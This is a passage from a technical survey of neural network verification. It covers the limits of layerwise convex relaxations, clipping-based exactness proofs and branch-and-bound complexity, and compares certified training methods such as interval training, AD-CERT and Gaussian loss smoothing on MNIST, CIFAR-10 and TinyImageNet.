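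Theorem 3.3 states that the error can be as large as one likes. Multiplying the example's output weights by 2T raises the true minimum to T but leaves the relaxed minimum at 0. For an input region with many dimensions, the network first reads off one coordinate and rescales its range to [−1, 1]. Changing the sign of the output gives the same error in the upper bound. (The region must contain more than one point, because P₁ is exact on a single input.)

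The size of this error does not by itself determine how hard a property is to certify. Multiplying a margin by 1,000 also multiplies the error by 1,000, but the true minimum and the bound keep their signs, so the property is no harder or easier to prove. Mao and colleagues also prove that the interval between the relaxed bounds can be any number of times longer than the true range. Scaling does not affect this relative error.

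The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is an extreme case. When both ReLUs are in the same layer, 2-ReLU bounds it exactly by 0. Now let the first hidden layer compute y = ReLU(x) and also pass on x + 1, and let the second hidden layer compute ReLU(x) again from x + 1. The output is still 0 for every x. But the hull after the first layer contains the point x = 0, y = 1/2, where the second layer correctly computes ReLU(0) = 0, so P₁ allows an output of 1/2. Moving one of the two identical neurons to the next layer therefore makes every layerwise relaxation inexact.

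### Relaxing many layers at once

A relaxation that covers more layers at a time can avoid these errors. The network with the two absolute values has five layers, three affine and two ReLU. P₃ bounds it exactly because one of its windows runs from the first ReLU layer to the second and so links x directly to the last hidden layer's outputs.

The proof of Theorem 4.2 shows that this remedy fails by adding padding between the two halves of the network. The padding consists of layers that copy their inputs. Since u₁ and u₂ are never negative and a ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged, ReLU layers can easily copy them without changing the network's function. If the padding is longer than r layers, no window of r layers can include layers from both halves.

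The relaxation then fails because it allows an assignment whose output is 0. In this assignment, x = 0, every copy of (u₁, u₂) equals (1, 1/2), and the rest of the network is computed correctly from these values. In any window that touches the first half, the values are the average of two true executions, from x = −1 and x = 1, so they lie in the window's hull. In any window that touches the second half, they are the correct outputs for the allowed input (1, 1/2), so they satisfy that window's constraints too.

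The argument still works if r grows with the network, as long as the relaxation covers only a fixed fraction α < 1 of the layers at a time. Each layer of padding lengthens the window by only α layers on average, so the padding eventually outgrows the window. For the example, the formula in the proof gives 12 layers when α = 1/2, seven of them padding. When α = 0.99, it gives 600 layers, 595 of them padding, and a window covers 594.

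Mao and colleagues describe this as a sharp threshold, with exact bounds at α = 1 and failures at every smaller fraction. The threshold concerns fractions, so a window that leaves out a few layers can still be exact. For instance, leaving out the first and last affine layers loses no precision, because affine layers preserve convexity. This is also why P₁ is exact for a network with one hidden layer, which counts as three layers here.

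### Sigmoid, tanh and other activations

The result for P₁ extends to every continuous non-polynomial activation function. Networks with such activations can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. One can therefore find a first half whose outputs form a non-convex set, and a second half that is large on all those outputs but close to 0 at a point in their convex hull that is not an output.

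Padding is harder without ReLUs, because a sigmoid layer cannot copy its input exactly. The ICLR version used layers that copy their inputs approximately and stated the result for all non-polynomial activations. But the proof needs the false point to be exactly the average of two true executions in every layer of a window, and small copying errors can break this equality.

The current version, from November 2026, uses a different chain of layers and covers a narrower class of activations. The activation σ must never give the same output for two inputs, and there must be two numbers a < b for which

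σ((a + b)/2) = (σ(a) + σ(b))/2

For sigmoid and tanh, any pair −c and c works. An affine layer maps the two true executions to a and b in every coordinate, which puts their average at (a + b)/2. The activation maps this average to the midpoint of the two outputs, and the next affine layer returns all three points to their original positions. The chain can repeat these steps any number of times. It never maps two different points to the same one, so no true execution can reach the false point.

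### The bad network comes last

For any input region, error size and relaxation of limited reach, these theorems show that there is a network on which the relaxation errs by that much. Every network has a relaxation that is exact for it, such as P_L with L equal to the network's depth, but no single relaxation of limited reach is exact for all networks.

The theorems don't establish how often trained image classifiers contain structures like the example, or how large the P₁ error on those classifiers is. A verifier could also recognise the padding in the proof of Theorem 4.2 and delete it before relaxing the network. Mao and colleagues argue that "single-neuron barrier" is a misnomer because the limit applies to every multi-neuron relaxation too. But Salman and colleagues measured a loss on actual classifiers, and joint constraints recovered much of it on some networks. The new theorem shows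 only that joint constraints can't always recover the whole loss.

The theorems cover relaxations whose constraints each stay within a limited window of layers. Read literally, the phrase "any convex relaxation" is too broad, because the convex hull of all true executions is a convex relaxation and gives exact bounds. The cuts in GCP-CROWN can link the first layer to the last, so Theorem 4.2 does not apply to them. A complete set of such cuts would give exact bounds, but finding it amounts to computing the convex hull of the whole network's executions.

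The hardness results for exact verification had already shown that no exact relaxation can be solved in polynomial time unless P = NP. The theorems of Mao and colleagues limit what constraints of a given reach can express. They don't assume P ≠ NP, and they hold however much time the relaxation takes.

### Exact bounds by changing the network

Mao and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 states that for every network f and every input polytope X, some other network g computes the same function on X and has exact P₁ bounds there. Every continuous piecewise linear function therefore has such a network.

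The proof has changed. A version from January 2025 and the ICLR version both add neurons that copy the network's input into every hidden layer. According to both versions, the last hidden layer then contains the input, so P₁ must produce the convex hull of the true input-output pairs.

The counterexample above shows that this argument fails. Its neuron u₁ = x + 1 is already a copy of the input, shifted by 1. Adding another copy of x gives the point (1, 1/2) a third coordinate of 0, the average of −1 and 1. The extended point is still in the hull, so the bound stays at 0 by Lemma 3.2. Copying x doesn't help because the relaxation already keeps the value of x but loses its connection to ReLU(x).

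The current version instead adds a clip to the end of the network. If t is the original output and m and M are its true minimum and maximum on X, the new output is

m + ReLU(t − m) − ReLU(t − M)

The clip equals t whenever t lies between m and M, so the function on X does not change. P₁ may allow values of t outside this range, but the clip maps them to m or M. Only one hidden layer separates t from the new output, so P₁ adds no further error, and the bounds are exactly m and M.

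This proof is valid, but m and M are the numbers a verifier is trying to find. The abstract of the ICLR paper describes adding "a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLU neurons", and a clip needs only two neurons per output.

Clipping does not distinguish P₁ from weaker relaxations either. As with the maximum of two numbers, a nested clip makes even interval bounds exact on one fixed input region. For the counterexample, m is 1/2 and M is 3/2, and the two kinds of clip give the following bounds:

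| Output | P₁ | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| t, without a clip | [0, 3/2] | [0, 3] |
| 1/2 + ReLU(t − 1/2) − ReLU(t − 3/2) | [1/2, 3/2] | [−1, 3] |
| 3/2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(t − 1/2)) | [1/2, 3/2] | [1/2, 3/2] |

Intervals fail on the clip in the second row because t appears in it twice.

Theorem 5.1 does not show that multi-neuron relaxations can do more than the triangle relaxation. It allows a different network for each input region, and the triangle relaxation can also give exact bounds under that condition. The ICLR version contrasts Theorem 5.1 with the theorem of Baader and colleagues that no ReLU network makes the triangle relaxation exact for max, but their theorem requires one network to have exact bounds on all boxes.

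The current version also reports a formalisation in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Such a check can catch gaps like the one in the copying argument, but it cannot show whether a correct theorem is informative, which is the difficulty with clipping.

### The maximum of many numbers

A firmer separation comes from a case study of the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes it one number at a time:

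max(x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃)

and so on, with one new ReLU for each further number. Mao and colleagues show that a relaxation much weaker than P₁ is enough. They call it M₁, and it takes the hull of one ReLU's output together with all the inputs of its layer, including those of stable neurons.

For two numbers, M₁ gives the exact upper bound of 1, like the multivariate relaxation of one neuron. The two differ from the third number on. Write m₂ for max(x₁, x₂). The multivariate relaxation gave an upper bound of 3/2 for three numbers because its box let the two terms of m₂ add up to 2. M₁ keeps the constraint that m₂ is at most 1. The second ReLU then has the output

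y₂ = ReLU(m₂ − x₃)

with m₂ and x₃ both between 0 and 1, which is the two-number problem again. Its hull includes y₂ ≤ 1 − x₃, so the network's output x₃ + y₂ is at most 1. In the previous section, the same inequality served as an example of a cut that depends on two layers. M₁ derives it one layer at a time, by passing the range of m₂ forward.

The argument repeats for any number of inputs because m₂ does not depend on x₃ or any later input. The pair (m₂, x₃) can take every combination of values in its box, so the set of true values is convex and taking the hull adds no false points. In the counterexample, the true values of u₁ and u₂ lie on a bent line, which is not convex.

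The argument also works on any smaller box inside the cube, because m₂ still covers an interval and still varies independently of the later numbers. A single network for max therefore has exact bounds under the multi-neuron relaxation M₁ on every box in the cube, without any constants that depend on the box. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite network achieves this under the triangle relaxation, even for the max of two numbers.

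### Counting the cases after splitting

P₁ also becomes exact if the verifier splits the input region finely enough. By Proposition 5.3, it is sufficient that, for each piece of the region, the pre-activations of every layer and the outputs each form a convex polytope. The hulls then add no false values that could affect the bounds. In the counterexample, one split at x = 0 is enough because (u₁, u₂) moves along a straight segment on each side, and P₁ then gives the exact minimum of 1/2.

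The ICLR version also calls this condition necessary, but it is necessary only if the bounds must stay exact whatever the later layers compute. In a particular network, the part of the hull that could make the bounds inexact may not affect them. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) together trace a bent line, yet P₁ bounds any linear function of them exactly.

The January 2025 version bounds the number of pieces that P₁ needs. A ReLU layer with n neurons, m of them unstable, multiplies this number by at most 2^m or 2^n − 1, whichever is smaller. For the counterexample, this gives 2 × 15 = 30, although two pieces are enough.

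To compare relaxations, Mao and colleagues define a method's partition complexity as the largest number of subproblems it may have to solve before its bounds are exact. This number can be infinite for a method that splits the input region into boxes and bounds each with intervals. For example, the network x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes the maximum of two numbers. Any finite division of the input square into boxes leaves a box [p, 1] × [q, 1] in the upper right corner, with p and q below 1. The interval upper bound on that box is 1 + (1 − p), which is above the true maximum of 1.

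Proposition 5.6 compares the number of subproblems that branch and bound needs under single-neuron and multi-neuron relaxations. The ICLR version states that multi-neuron relaxations need at most as many subproblems as there are activation patterns, and that single-neuron relaxations need at least that many. The second claim is false if the search may stop as soon as its bounds are exact. For example, a network consisting of one ReLU on [−1, 1] has two activation patterns, but the triangle relaxation bounds it exactly without a split.

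The current version proves a weaker statement, that P₁ needs no more subproblems than a single-neuron relaxation. It also requires the single-neuron search to continue until every neuron is stable, but lets the search with P₁ stop earlier. This rule favours P₁, but the inequality does not depend on it. If both searches could stop once their bounds were exact, P₁ would still resolve every subproblem that a single-neuron relaxation resolves, because it is at least as tight.

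P₁ sometimes needs strictly fewer subproblems than a single-neuron relaxation. The network for the maximum of d numbers has d − 1 unstable neurons and 2^(d−1) activation patterns. Mao and colleagues show that a single-neuron search that starts by splitting the first neuron must go through all of these patterns, while P₁ needs only the original problem. Each split of the first neuron leaves two problems, each the maximum of d − 1 numbers, and no single-neuron relaxation bounds those exactly in this network.

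However, the exponential difference depends on the splitting order. Suppose the search splits the last neuron first and can stop on a case once its bounds are exact. If that neuron is off, the output is the last number, which lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds are exact and the case needs no more splitting. If it is on, the output is the maximum of the other d − 1 numbers, and the search repeats the step on them, finishing after d cases. For ten numbers, the worst order takes 512 cases and this order takes 10.

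Partition complexity also does not count the time needed to compute each bound. For the maximum, this matters little, because the number of constraints grows only linearly with d. In general, though, the direct way to compute the convex hull of a ReLU layer enumerates all the sign patterns of its unstable neurons, so P₁ avoids splitting only by handling a similar number of cases inside the relaxation.

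## Tighter relaxations and networks trained to be verified

Another network computes the same margin as the toy network:

F(v) = 0.7 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(v + 0.5))

Even interval bounds give this network's exact minimum, 0.2. Since different weights can compute the same function, training can favor weights for which a weak relaxation is accurate. This is the main reply to the convex relaxation barrier, which hardly matters for a network on which a loose relaxation is nearly exact. Salman and colleagues had already found one such network, trained with certified training, on which the barrier was within a third of a percentage point of the exact robust error.

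### Training on a bound

Classifiers usually learn by adjusting their weights to lower the loss

ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

where mᵢ is the true class's margin over rival class i. Adversarial training computes the margins at an input found by an attack. Certified training replaces them with lower bounds that hold over the whole box. The loss falls as the margins grow, so the result is an upper bound on the worst loss in the box. Training can lower this bound by making the network more robust or by making the relaxation tighter on it.

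Training with interval bounds makes the relaxation tighter partly because it leaves fewer neurons unstable. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) ran 50 random inputs from each box through MNIST networks and counted the neurons that switched between on and off. At ε = 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. Sampling can miss some unstable neurons, but for the certified networks the counts were close to the upper bounds computed with intervals.

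Interval training also constrains the weights. Suppose two active neurons both output a value x that can vary by 1 in either direction, and the next layer combines them with weights 1 and −0.5. The result can vary by only 0.5 in either direction, but the interval bound is 1.5 because it doesn't account for the cancellation. With weights 1 and 0.5, the true variation and the interval bound are both 1.5. The ratio of the true variation to the interval bound, called propagation tightness, is 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Training that pushes this ratio towards 1 discourages cancellation, even where fitting the data requires it.

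### The cost in accuracy

The table shows how much these constraints reduce performance. The figures for the first three methods come from the CTBENCH tests. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, the method in the last column. It adds a weighted interval loss to a term that pulls the network's predictions on attacked images towards those of an adversarially trained "teacher" on the clean images. All figures are percentages of test images. The second figure in each pair is the share that survives attack for EDAC and the share certified for the other two methods.

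| Data and ε | Ordinary training | EDAC | Intervals | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.58 / 98.95 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.51 / 95.02 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 89.18 / 72.42 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.95 / 42.48 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.79 / 33.16 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

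On MNIST, certified training lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, AD-CERT's accuracy is 38 points below that of ordinary training. Adversarial training already loses 12 of those points, so about 25 are lost to make robustness provable.

In return, the verifier can certify many images, which it usually can't do after adversarial training. In the CTBENCH tests, given 1,000 seconds per image, it certified none of the first ten images for any EDAC network, though ten is a small sample. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested 500 images on other adversarially trained networks and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but 17.4% on TinyImageNet.

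Small differences between certified training methods mean little, because results depend heavily on tuning. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, reached 64.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in the original experiments, but 59.8% when Melis and colleagues retrained it with their settings.

### More accurate networks are harder to verify

AD-CERT and other recent methods recover some accuracy by weakening the interval loss. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

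(1 − τ) × adversarial loss + τ × interval loss

with τ between 0 and 1. This mixture is not a sound upper bound on the worst loss, but soundness matters only when the finished network is verified.

The verification gap, the difference between the share of images that survive attack and the share certified, is larger when networks are trained with a weaker interval loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the CTBENCH tests used MN-BaB, which combines joint constraints with branch and bound. On the interval-trained network, MN-BaB certified 55.99% of images and 56.10% survived attack, so a better verifier could certify at most 0.11 percentage points more. On the MTL-IBP network, 64.41% were certified and 67.69% survived attack. For CC-Dist, De Palma reports averages of 64.43% and 70.62% with a different verifier.

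At small radii, the networks with the most certified images had a propagation tightness close to 0, so interval bounds are far from exact on them, and certifying those images depends on stronger verification after training. A loose relaxation is nearly exact mainly on networks that have lost much more accuracy.

The 2026 verification competition included six networks trained with MTL-IBP. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's designers first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network. They then chose 60 properties, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide in 1,000 seconds. They chose these 18 deliberately, so their share of the 60 does not show how common such failures are.

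### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* and found that training with tighter ones gave worse results, even though tighter relaxations verify more images on a given network. The table shows their results for a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, using the same relaxation for training and certification. They measured tightness by applying each relaxation to the same ordinarily trained network and taking the area under the curve of images certified at each radius.

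| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact equations for everything else. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals to compute l and u and DeepPoly for the final bound. Across six combinations of data and network, intervals lost only once, when CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1% against 40.4%.

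Tightness itself cannot cause the harm. hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so with the best weights for intervals, it would certify every image that intervals certify, and perhaps more. The best possible result with hBox is therefore at least as good as with intervals, but training with hBox failed to find weights that good.

### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the training loss, continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation is continuous if its bounds never jump when the weights change slightly. Its sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, each output bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ, and the sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have.

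Their smallest example has one neuron and one weight w:

ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1

For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. DeepPoly chooses the lower line that minimizes the area of the relaxation. It uses y ≥ 0 when w ≤ 0, which gives a bound of 1, and y ≥ x + w when w > 0, which gives a bound of w. DeepZ always uses the line parallel to the upper one, which gives a bound of (1 + w²)/2.

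| Lower bound | w = −0.5 | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepPoly | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepZ | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.625 | 1 |

At w = 0.1, lowering the weight to 0 would raise DeepPoly's bound from 0.1 to 1. But the gradient points towards w = 1, because it contains no information about the jump. DeepZ's bound has no jump, but it is a curve with a local minimum at w = 0.

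In larger networks the curves can be far more complicated. Intervals and hBox always have sensitivity 1, but for DeepZ and DeepPoly the calculated worst-case limit on sensitivity is already 60,000 in a network with three affine layers, two ReLU layers and 100 neurons per layer. High-degree functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

The comparison of the five relaxations can't show that these two properties are the cause, since any other advantage unique to intervals could explain the results equally well. A more controlled test loosened the intervals. One version widened them by a fixed amount before every ReLU. When that amount was 1, this continuous version certified 80.0% of images on average. Other versions widened the intervals by less, but by an amount that jumped as the weights changed. Although these versions were tighter, one with very many jumps certified 57.0%,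 while one with few jumps certified 81.8%. So discontinuity can outweigh the benefit of tighter intervals, but a few jumps did no visible harm.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations. Removing the jumps usually made the bounds looser or more sensitive, and no modified relaxation beat intervals.

### Gaussian loss smoothing

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the relaxations and changed the loss. They replaced the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

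L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise)

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They proved that the smoothed loss has no jumps and that its local minima are shallower, provided that the original loss does not grow too fast. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, the gradient of DeepPoly's bound at w = 0.1 changes from 1 to about −1.6. It now points towards the nearby weights where the bound is 1. Too much smoothing would flatten the loss and remove the useful minima as well.

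The average has to be estimated by sampling, which Balauca and colleagues did in two ways. PGPE draws random changes to the weights, compares the loss after adding and after subtracting each one, and moves the weights in the directions that lower the loss. This detects jumps and needs no gradients, but some runs took more than a week on eight graphics processors. RGS averages ordinary gradients at two nearby points and is up to 40 times faster.

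The table shows the percentage of images that MN-BaB certified. Smoothing means PGPE for CNN3 (5,000 to 7,000 weights) and RGS for CNN5 (166,000 to 1.2 million weights). The last column shows results for the best method that mixes intervals with attacks.

| Network and data | ε | Intervals | DeepPoly | DeepPoly, smoothed | Best mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3, MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 | not given |
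| CNN3, MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.28 | not given |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 38.95 | not given |
| CNN3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 22.19 | not given |
| CNN5, MNIST | 0.1 | 95.82 | 95.95 | 97.15 | 96.28 |
| CNN5, MNIST | 0.3 | 87.71 | not given | 87.04 | 88.68 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 45.36 | 53.16 | 54.91 | 53.81 |
| CNN5, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 29.12 | not given | 25.25 | 29.62 |
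| CNN5, TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 13.92 | not given | 19.73 | 18.07 |

Smoothed DeepPoly beats every interval-based method tested on the same network at small radii, but the paradox remains at large radii. On CNN5 at 2/255, DeepPoly already certified eight points more than intervals with ordinary gradients, so there was no paradox for smoothing to remove. The choice of verifier may matter here, since Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, while MN-BaB can also certify networks on which that relaxation is loose.

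It is also unclear why RGS works. Averaging gradients cannot capture a jump. In the one-neuron example, the averaged gradient at w = 0.1 is still positive, about 0.84. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not follow the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps. Adding noise also does not help every relaxation. On CNN3 with MNIST at 0.1, RGS lowered the result for intervals from 91.23% to 90.46%. Perhaps RGS mainly reduces the effect of sensitivity.

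DeepPoly takes too much computation to train CNN7, the network of up to 17 million weights used in the CTBENCH tests. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, smoothed DeepPoly reached 59.34% on a wider CNN5 with 1.25 million weights, while MTL-IBP reached 64.41% on CNN7. So far, a larger network with looser bounds is the better choice.

### Expressivity or optimisation

Baader and colleagues give a reason to keep trying to train with tighter relaxations. For functions of one input, these relaxations are exact on many more networks, so they expect training to have effectively more networks to choose from, if it can overcome the optimisation problems. Their theorems give less support for this on images, which have many inputs. With two or more inputs, no single-neuron relaxation can be exact for max on every box, so exactness is no reason to prefer DeepPoly to intervals there.

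Optimisation difficulty explains more of the measurements. It is the only explanation for hBox doing worse than intervals. It also fits the results for CNN5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where smoothed DeepPoly certified 25.25% of images when trained from scratch but 29.25% when training started from interval-trained weights. The network trained from scratch withstood attack on only 25.93% of images, so most of the shortfall was in robustness rather than certifiability. Balauca and colleagues instead suggest that DeepPoly constrains the network too weakly at large radii to make it certifiable.

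The tightness of a relaxation therefore seems to limit the quality of the network that training could find, while optimisation determines how close training gets to that limit. A tighter relaxation is worth using in training only if its loss is also easy enough to optimise.

### Training with joint constraints

In their paper on the universal convex barrier, Mao and colleagues note that existing certified training uses single-neuron relaxations, and they suggest that multi-neuron relaxations may work better. They base this on the theorem they proved by clipping the output, which is weak support because clipping can do the same for intervals on a fixed region. Their result on the maximum of many numbers supports the suggestion better.

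PGPE could already train with joint constraints, because it needs only the value of the loss. Balauca and colleagues propose this for very small networks in safety-critical uses, such as aircraft control. Their closest experiment used α-CROWN, which optimises its slopes, to train a network of 1,100 weights. The network was certified on 85.15% of MNIST images, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly trained the same way, so the extra tightness barely helped in that test.

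For ordinary image classifiers, computing time is a serious obstacle. Balauca and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 160 epochs, which requires eight million sets of bounds. PRIMA took 16 seconds per image on a small CIFAR-10 network, so at that speed the bounds would take about four years to compute without parallel computing. Joint constraints could also add new jumps to the loss. PRIMA groups neurons by the areas of their triangles, so a tiny change in the weights can change the groups and therefore the bound.
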